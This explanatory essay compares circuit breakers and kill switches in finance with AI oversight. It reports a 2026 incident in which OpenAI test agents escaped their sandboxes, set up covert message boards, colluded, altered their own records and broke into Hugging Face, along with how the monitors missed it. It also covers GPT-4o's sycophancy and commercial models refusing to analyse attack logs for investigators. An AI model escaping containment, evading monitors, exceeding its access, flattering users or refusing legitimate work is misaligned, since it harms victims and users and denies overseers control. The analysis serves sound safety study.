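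Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule. It had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order-sending system malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it complied, and did not notice the difference. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the disaster.

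In October 2013, 14 months after the failure, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's trading losses were about 38 times as large. The case counts against the idea that firms will control their machines because failures are expensive. Knight could expect to pay for much of the damage itself, yet it lacked controls that would have cost very little by comparison, although one of its own trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some strategies. The SEC's findings suggest that nobody at Knight had imagined this particular failure, and a financial incentive does little to make a firm guard against a danger it hasn't thought of.

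### Where to set the limit

US exchanges first adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day in 1987. Under the current rules, which date from 2012, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes when it is 13% below that close, and for the rest of the day when it is 20% below. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. Software checks the index every second and sends out the halt messages, so nobody has to decide whether the fall is serious enough.

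A second set of rules, called Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual stocks. It keeps the price of most large companies' shares within 5% of their average over the previous five minutes, so a share that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95 or above $105. The bands are wider for smaller companies and near the close of trading. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. Because the bands move with the average price, they allow a gradual decline but not a sudden drop to one cent.

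The triggers are hard to set well. In October 1997 the US circuit breaker stopped trading for 30 minutes after the Dow had fallen about 4.5%. The Dow kept falling when trading resumed, and within 24 minutes it hit the second trigger, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges concluded that the triggers were too low and too close together. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker with almost the same flaw.

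| Circuit breaker | First trigger | Second trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | about 4.5%, 30-minute halt | about 7%, closed for the day | about 2.5 points |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, 15-minute halt | 7%, closed for the day | 2 points |
| United States since 2012 | 7%, 15-minute halt | 13%, 15-minute halt | 6 points |

China's breaker closed the market on two of its first four trading days. On the second of these, 7 January, prices reached the 7% trigger one minute after trading resumed from the first halt, as Kohlmann (2016) reports in *China's regulators change rules*. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day. Its spokesman said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but admitted that it had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Investors had other reasons to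 be nervous, including the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. But the triggers were clearly too sensitive for such a volatile market. The research firm IHS, cited by Kohlmann, estimated that they would have tripped 20 times in the last quarter of 2015.

A circuit breaker can also cause the selling it is supposed to stop. An investor who needs cash today and thinks the market may close in ten minutes will sell now. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that prices become much more volatile as the market approaches a halt, which makes the halt more likely, and finds support for this in market data. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) concludes that the Chinese halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed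 the adjustment of prices, but *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect between China's two triggers. This disagreement may never be settled, because the Chinese halts occurred on only two days.

The American rules had their first real test in March 2020, when selling driven by fear of the pandemic halted trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th the halt came one second after the market opened, before most shares in the index had traded. The mechanism itself worked. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and after each halt every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the scheduled restart. The slowest step was manual. CME's staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped the related futures by hand about a minute later, by which time traders had exchanged some 4,400 contracts.

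It is less certain whether the halts calmed traders. The index fell further after reopening on all four days. The MWCB Working Group points out that the index never reached the 13% trigger, that prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and that there was no sign of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. But the group consisted of the exchanges that run the system, advised by large trading firms, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts. A study by the exchanges' industry association, described by Global Trading, also found that traders held back before the halts. The bands for single shares also paused more than 28% of listed stocks at least once that month, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. The SEC made the New York exchange's market-wide rules permanent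 in March 2022, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2022).

American exchanges took 24 years and several embarrassments to arrive at the present triggers, even though they had excellent price data. A company that wants to limit how many files an AI agent may delete in an hour has much less evidence for choosing that limit.

### When the traders are AI agents

Financial regulators must decide whether rules for simple programs will also work for AI agents. In 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that trading agents might learn that volatile markets are profitable and start causing volatility on purpose, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*. This would be a clear case of misalignment, since nobody would have told the agents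 to do it, but their owners might be slow to object while the profits came in.

Regulators have paid even more attention to herding, where many agents make the same trade at the same time. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 about traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data. This is the same problem as checkers sharing a blind spot. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is using simulations to study herding. The Bank mentioned this in a letter rejecting a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI.

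Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in June 2026. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and she doubted that a human in the loop could cover everything they do. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that by July the Bank was exploring kill switches for AI trading. In September its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for such a switch without waiting for new regulation, according to Popowicz (2026) in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. In November the Financial Policy Committee examined how agents at different institutions could affect markets by reacting to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous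 financial AI* (2026). Jonathan Hall, a committee member, also warned that agents could collude or threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

A kill switch would have been ideal for Knight, where one firm's system was plainly broken. It is less suited to herding, because each agent may stay within its own firm's limits while the group causes a crash. Switching off many agents at once could also remove the buyers the market needs. Something like this happened in 2010, when trading firms shut down their programs and some shares fell to a cent. For herding, a market-wide pause is probably safer than a switch at each firm, because it stops sellers as well as buyers.

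Bank deposits are harder to protect in this way. Barr also warned that AI agents could move customers' money out of a bank faster than the bank can respond. A bank that stops withdrawals for 15 minutes alerts its customers that something is wrong, whereas an exchange can stop trading for that long without ruining anyone. Customers who expected a freeze would have reason to withdraw their money first, a more dangerous form of the magnet effect. At a June 2026 meeting of experts convened by the Bank of England, one member suggested that agents which actively drive customers' behaviour need stronger controls, including kill switches (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

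The evidence so far consists of warnings and simulations, and the danger may be smaller than regulators fear. But regulators are preparing for it in automated trading, where stopping a machine is unusually easy.

### Agents on the open internet

An exchange can stop trading, whatever a trader's intentions or skill, because every order has to pass through its computers. Shares were harder to protect than futures in 2010 largely because they traded in many places, and the exchanges needed common rules to fix this. An AI agent on the open internet can send emails, open accounts and rent computers from dozens of companies, and none of them can stop all its activity. The company that runs the model on its own servers comes closest to Knight's position as a broker, since it can cut off a customer's access. Nobody has that power over a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

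Exchanges also have something simple to measure, such as a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which traders can agree has happened even if they disagree about why. An AI agent's payments and file deletions are just as easy to count, but its misleading messages are not, as the simulated town showed.

In 2010, the exchanges could cancel the worst trades before money and shares changed hands, because buyers of US shares did not officially receive them until three days after the trade. A 24-hour hold on an invoice agent's payments also leaves time to cancel them, but most of what agents do online takes effect immediately.

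Finally, every order on an exchange goes through a registered broker with money to lose. The SEC could therefore identify Knight as the firm whose system failed on 1 August 2012 and require it to hire an outside consultant to review its controls. Even with these records, prosecutors took years to charge Sarao. Short-lived agents like those in Arbel and colleagues' example would be even harder to trace. Regulators could require owners to register their agents, but criminals would be unlikely to comply.

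Unlike Knight's old program, a misaligned agent might try to hide its orders and stay connected if stopping it would interfere with its goal. Better rules can't remove this difference. The five-second pause would still work against such an agent, provided that the agent could not tamper with the exchange, but the open internet has no such exchange. An AI company that runs its own agents on its own computers is in a much better position, because it can record what they do, set limits in advance and switch off the machines.

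## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran these agents on its own computers but only began stopping them more than eight days after the break-in started. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack itself, without knowing whose agents they were.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so it switches off some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Most of the trouble came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained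 to be very persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out of the sandbox.

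OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, names the search for solutions online as a primary cause of the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reach the somewhat different conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the right flags by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents had no need to attack another company.

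### Two months of warnings

The problems began during training, well before the hacking test. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet when it had no internet access. The agent tried to get around the block and failed. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file used an internal service, which supplied software to all the agents, to leave a note asking the others for it. Other agents found the notes there and added their own, turning the service into a message board that OpenAI had not planned.

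The timeline below follows OpenAI's report, with the end of the attack taken from Hugging Face's own reconstruction. All times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and the internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Security software raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
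| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared service until it went down | OpenAI found an intruder's administrator account, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet at 00:06 and had a new message board by 16:01 | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, starting at 04:38 on the 11th | Hugging Face cut off network access; the last recorded action came at 14:14 on the 13th |
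| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own research network | Security software raised an alert at 12:03; staff began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and blocked the test completely |

OpenAI told the public about its part on 21 July.

The alerts of 27 June and 19 July, the discovery of the intruder's account on 5 July and most of the attack on Hugging Face all happened at weekends. This probably slowed Hugging Face's staff down, but nothing in OpenAI's description of the events suggests that it slowed OpenAI's.

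### How Hugging Face stopped the attack

The agents were busiest on Saturday 11 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze, gives a total of 17,613 recorded actions, with 7,677 on that day, an average of more than five a minute. At 22:43 that day, a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of linked computers. Someone had given its account far too many permissions by mistake.

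Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with discovering the break-in. The company's security software uses language models to sort through warning signals, and several signals together revealed the attack. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", which suggests that its staff noticed it on Monday, about two days after the agents first got in.

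The security software produced signals while the attack was still going on. According to noze, several systems did so, but nothing raised the severity of the alerts, and the signals were not connected in time. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, adds that the early probes were each too minor to reach the threshold for escalation. The security company Anzenna says instead, in *The agent was cheating on a test*, that the system connected the signals correctly but never paged anyone. Either way, most of the delay was in getting the signals from the software to the staff. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

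Once Hugging Face's staff knew of the attack, they cut off network access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. They could do this without knowing who the attacker was, just as the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash didn't depend on knowing the cause. Hugging Face wrote in its announcement that it had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it.

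Hugging Face may also have been lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not determine. There were half as many recorded actions that day as on Saturday, so part of the attack was fading before Hugging Face stopped it.

The damage was limited. noze reports that the agents reached five datasets of solutions to hacking tests, among other things, and that Hugging Face found no changes to the models and software it offers the public. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private collections of source code.

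Hugging Face's investigation was an outside check on OpenAI's models, but safeguards on other companies' models got in the way. Staff wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused, because the logs were full of attack commands and they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, which they ran on their own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model lacks the context to judge a request fits this case well.

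### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the attack, as a worried customer that wanted to know whether the attacker had reached any of its data.

Two days later, OpenAI's security software raised an alert because the company's agents were using internal accounts in unusual ways. The agents had moved on to OpenAI's own research network, and their actions there played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If they had left that network alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realise what they had done elsewhere.

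OpenAI connected the two incidents almost by accident. While cleaning up on 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face passwords among the files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same when Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack without help.

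Until then, neither company could complete the five steps alone. Hugging Face had noticed the harm and stopped it on its own systems but could not switch off the agents, and OpenAI, which could, did not know it had a reason to. Agents went on working inside OpenAI for six days after Hugging Face had locked them out, and nothing Hugging Face did could have protected their next target.

### Response times

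Hugging Face's response time is fairly easy to calculate. The agents first extracted internal data from one of its servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and their last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July:

48 hours + 9 hours 36 minutes = 57 hours 36 minutes.

For OpenAI, the answer depends on which act counts as the first harmful one. Every figure below is measured up to 17:37 on 19 July, when staff began stopping the test. The figures are minimums because OpenAI did not finish blocking the test until the next day.

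| Starting point | Time until OpenAI began stopping the test |
|---|---|
| First unauthorised internet access through the shared service, 26 May | about 54 days |
| Return to the internet after the repair, 8 July | 11 days 17 hours |
| First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days 13 hours |
| Security alert, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The third figure is the fairest to compare with Hugging Face's, and it is about three and a half times as long. The first better measures how long OpenAI had lost control, since the sandbox was meant to keep agents off the internet. A company could make itself look quite fast by quoting the fourth.

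Even those five and a half hours were enough for the agents to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and take full control of one of the machines underneath their sandbox, according to OpenAI's timeline. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began shutting the test down, an agent also solved its assigned task in the intended way.

After stopping the test, OpenAI still had to find every place where the experimental model and related models were running. By 23 July it believed it had shut them all down, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running. Shutting down an AI model is therefore less simple than it sounds, even when the company owns all the machines.

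The agents shared the first stolen Hugging Face passwords on their message board 26 minutes after getting in. They had administrator access to several clusters after about 18 hours, and began copying private source code after about 44. A security team that works through the weekend could have prevented the administrator access and the copying, but only an automatic stop, or a warning before the attack began, would have prevented the password sharing. Hugging Face could replace the stolen passwords afterwards, so that harm was largely reversible, but it could not undo the copying of its source code.

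### Why the warnings did not add up

OpenAI had at least three opportunities to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, and each time the people involved seem to have seen a different part of the problem. In May, the team saw agents leaving notes and going online. In June, the responders started from strange network traffic. In July, the obvious problem was a broken server with an intruder's account on it.

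The June responders came closest to understanding what was happening. They traced the traffic to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. But eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not realize that the board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. They saw a security hole and had it fixed.

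The staff made a sensible repair for the problem they knew about. They removed the shared password, closed the hole they had found and told the software's maker about it. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board. It could not erase what the experimental model had learned, because OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection both worked. The records of one of the training runs behind the model showed a sharp rise in serious cases of unauthorised communication, but OpenAI did not look for this until later. On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, the agents found a new way to leave each other messages.

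The blogger thezvi, in *What Happened*, calls letting the models continue training after the repair an "utterly insane move". That is harsh on the leaders who did not know about the message board, but some OpenAI staff knew, which makes the company as a whole harder to defend.

Unclear authority probably made this worse. On 27 June the on-call staff advised that nobody had to stop the test, and OpenAI did not say in its account who could have overruled them. Afterwards, OpenAI promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff had not been sure of these things. Knight Capital's engineers had a similar problem in 2012.

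Another possible cause is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, she described how engineers and managers had found damage to the rubber seals of the booster rockets after several flights. The design did not allow for any damage, but each shuttle had come back safely, so they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. This can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule, because every safe return makes the next exception look reasonable.

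AI developers often see models cheat. OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, a common and long-standing problem. Most cases are harmless shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website. In a hacking test, attacking computers is the agent's job, so if staff could trace an alert to such a test, they had an innocent explanation for it. By late June, agents had also been leaving files in the shared service for two months without obvious damage.

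Vaughan's idea fits the decision of 27 June well, because the responders knew roughly what was happening and let it go on. It fits the July repair less well, because the leaders seem not to have known. The on-call staff's thinking is also uncertain, since the detailed account of their decision comes from their employer.

The technical barriers that isolated the agents from one another and from the internet depended partly on the same service, so agents that could misuse it could get past both. This is another form of the shared blind spot from reliability engineering. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security goal.

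### A monitor that was not running

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors could have helped, but they did not cover these tests. They already covered many of its important training runs and most of its internal coding agents. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

If so, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, in time to prevent the whole attack. The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour with hindsight, and they may miss a different kind in the next incident. The monitors also rely on models continuing to reason in text that they can read. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents altered parts of their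 own records, although only on a small scale.

False alarms matter too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. A test with 50,000 agents would then produce

50,000 × 0.001 = 50

false alarms. Staff who dismiss 50 alerts in a row will be quicker to dismiss the next, which is how deviance becomes normal in the first place. OpenAI's claim about the earlier page would be more convincing with a figure for how often the same monitor pages people for nothing.

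An alert is only useful if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff got one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and let the test continue. The more important change may therefore be the new rule for responding to severe alerts, under which the activity no longer continues by default. When a severe alert arrives, at any hour, the people who receive it have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

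The rule has weaknesses. "Expects" is weaker than "requires", and the people who decide whether an alert is false work for the company that wants the results. OpenAI also aims for a monitor's warning to reach staff within 30 minutes, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. The agents needed less than half that time to share Hugging Face's first passwords. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision, as a circuit breaker does.

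OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also building a way to stop every test of a given type across the company at once, which would have helped in July.

Some of OpenAI's other findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that known methods could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's products include an automatic reviewer, a second model that examines risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. The agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they used the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. Part of that improvement comes from the model's own dispositions, because standing instructions only work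 if the model follows them, whereas the automatic reviewer is entirely an outside check.

### Pressure after the disclosure

Public pressure on OpenAI began once the story was out. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date for it. It published the report on 26 August.

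OpenAI had a lot to lose. It was preparing to go public, which could bring its employees and executives millions or even billions of dollars, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). California later sued the company over the incident.

The response delayed some of OpenAI's own work. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Fortune reports that an OpenAI security engineer said at a conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The magazine also points out that OpenAI may have moved computing power from other research to its investigation, without spending anything extra.

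This kind of commercial pressure is supposed to keep AI companies careful, but here it seems to have worked after the damage was done. On 27 June, stopping the test would have had an immediate downside, while a scandal was only a possibility. Much of the later pressure depended on Hugging Face, which found the attack and announced it five days before OpenAI did. A victim with worse security might never have noticed the attack.

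### The outside investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who joined them under contract. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. They asked how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out that some was missing. OpenAI then invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total.

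Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. While it was active, one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Others refused to take part. This division of labour makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that looks at one agent at a time may see only a small and fairly innocent piece of a large project.

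Platformer reports that the investigation changed Cotra's understanding of the attack, which involved more agents and more message boards than people had known.

The three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Even at two hours each, one person would need 2,600 hours to read them all, which is more than a year of full-time work. So the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also warn that their data missed a small fraction of the activity. Their numbers are therefore estimates, although their broad account agrees with OpenAI's.

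Their investigation reveals less about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. The incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, OpenAI's investigation and its plans for improvement were outside their scope. They were studying how the agents behaved, so they left it to OpenAI to explain who knew what in May and why the test continued in June.

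OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 short passages, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report. The investigators were allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments.

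These terms are easy to criticise. OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates, supplied the data and had final say over what was published. An airline doesn't get to do any of this after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that these concerns affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and point out that OpenAI was very forthcoming and gave them more data whenever they asked.

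Their reply is partly reasonable, since the public learned far more under these terms than it would have from OpenAI alone. But the reply also confirms the main criticism, because investigators who need to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. The effect is likely to be strongest on questions that embarrass managers, and the investigation's scope had already excluded most of those.

Wijk and colleagues hope their work will set a precedent for independent investigations of misalignment incidents. To find the root cause of this one, an investigator would have to interview the team that noticed the message board in May and the staff who were on call on 27 June, and read what they wrote to each other at the time. Such investigations will probably involve other developers too. The industry analyst Kennedy (2026) already discusses the break-in together with related incidents in *Agentic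 containment escapes*, and OpenAI says reward hacking occurs in all of today's leading language models. OpenAI also expects many models from other developers, including openly available ones, to reach similar hacking ability soon. People who run the openly available models on their own computers may have no security team to alert if something goes wrong.

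## GPT-4o's flattery, a harm that users liked

Flattery is a hard test for outside checks, especially for markets, which only correct a fault if customers dislike it. People flattered by a chatbot may never notice a problem, and may reward the company by using the chatbot more. Hugging Face's staff, by contrast, wanted the intruders out as soon as they knew about them.

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not intended this, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly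 discourages sycophancy. The behaviour was therefore a form of misalignment, though much less dramatic than hacking.

### How user ratings entered training

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, among other things. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

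The new signal was not a foolish idea, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The better answer then depends on how much the ratings count:

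| Weight of user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Once user ratings make up more than a third of the total, training favours flattery, although nobody has asked for it.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

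### Why OpenAI launched it

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it, and the New York Times later reported that they were also more likely to come back to it each day.

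The only doubts came from expert testers, some of whom told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good numbers and launched the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was a much weaker check than it seemed, because OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then judged it partly by counting them. Both the training and the trial were liable to miss harm that users liked, and a larger trial would have had the same problem. The experts' judgement was more independent because it didn't depend on what users enjoyed, but the experts had no power to stop the launch. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look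 good, and to test for sycophancy directly.

### Five days

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI had expected a subtle change and had not announced it properly, but users noticed quickly. In one widely shared example, ChatGPT praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a darker example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for and received affirmations that celebrated hunger. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison called the episode "a big story" and said several journalists had already contacted him.

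By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The partial fix therefore took about three days and the complete one about five. OpenAI took longer to stop its hacking agents, even counting only from the first theft of Hugging Face's data.

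Public complaints succeeded here without a regulator or court having to act, and the resulting fix reached a product that 500 million people used each week. Much of this success was due to favourable circumstances. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, had the old version ready, and had made one recent change that everybody could blame.

The best-known examples, though, came from people who were joking or testing the model. Someone who really had an eating disorder and found the affirmations comforting would have had little reason to post them as a complaint. The change was also abrupt, so users could compare the model with the one they had talked to the week before. If OpenAI had made the model a little more agreeable each month, there might have been no outcry. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's second account, argues that the update made things much worse but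 that ChatGPT had already been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while. The rollback did not fix that earlier problem.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Experiments suggest that users like flattery and often don't recognise it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested how often 11 leading models approved of users' actions. The models approved 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

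The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, each participant discussed a real conflict from their life with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Part of the harm fell on the other person in the conflict, who couldn't have complained about the conversation because they never saw it.

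*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them and chose them when given the choice. Short conversations with them made participants' views more extreme and more certain. Participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the ones that challenged them highly biased, so if they had been reporting bias to a regulator, they would have reported the wrong chatbots.

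Both studies used brief conversations, and people who want to use a chatbot again right afterwards may not keep returning for months, since some may tire of constant praise. The daily return rates in OpenAI's trial are closer to what happens in the market, but the trial was small, and only OpenAI has the data.

Flattery mostly strengthens what people already believe. Persuasion is a more general danger, because a misaligned system could use it to change those beliefs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.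 Developers can change a model's additional training within weeks, as OpenAI did in April, so an existing model can become more persuasive without getting larger.

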